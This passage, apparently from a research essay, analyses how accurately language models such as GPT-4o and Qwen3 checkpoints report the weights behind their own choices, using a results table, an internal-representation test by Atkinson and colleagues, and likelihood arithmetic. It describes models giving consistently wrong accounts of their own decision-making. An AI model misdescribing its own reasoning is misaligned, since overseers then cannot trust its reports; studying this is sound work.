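| GPT-4o, trained to report | 0.74 | 0.45 | 77% | 3.3:1 |
| Qwen3-32B, step 3,000 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 81% | 4.3:1 |

The figures are approximate, because the trained weights weren't normally distributed and the two studies averaged their correlations differently. They still rule out treating a self-report as an exact explanation. A hard likelihood would give the model's actual weights zero probability in every row. Even the best reporter gets about one sign in five wrong, and DogWalk showed that a wrong sign can do a lot of damage.

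A learner also has to know which row applies, and it can't tell from good choices, because both Qwen3 checkpoints chose well. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, r would be negative, so a learner that assumed a positive value would move its estimates the wrong way. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign of accurate reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and estimated how much each trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters, compared with 0.08 in inaccurate ones.

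This distinguishes groups better than individuals, because the standard deviation was 0.26 among accurate reporters and 0.10 among the others. If both groups are roughly normal, a model with a similarity of 0.1 is only about four times as likely to come from the inaccurate group as from the accurate one. Even that ratio comes from clear-cut cases, since Atkinson and colleagues kept only pairs in which one model's reports correlated above 0.9 with its choices and the other's correlated below 0.3.

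Without such a test, a learner can average over the possibilities. If it assigns equal probability to the two Qwen3 rows, a reported sign is right about 70 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3:1. Asking the same model again would add little, because the reported weights were already averages over 10 replies in the first study and 24 in the second. Most of the remaining error is probably a consistent misdescription that further replies would repeat.
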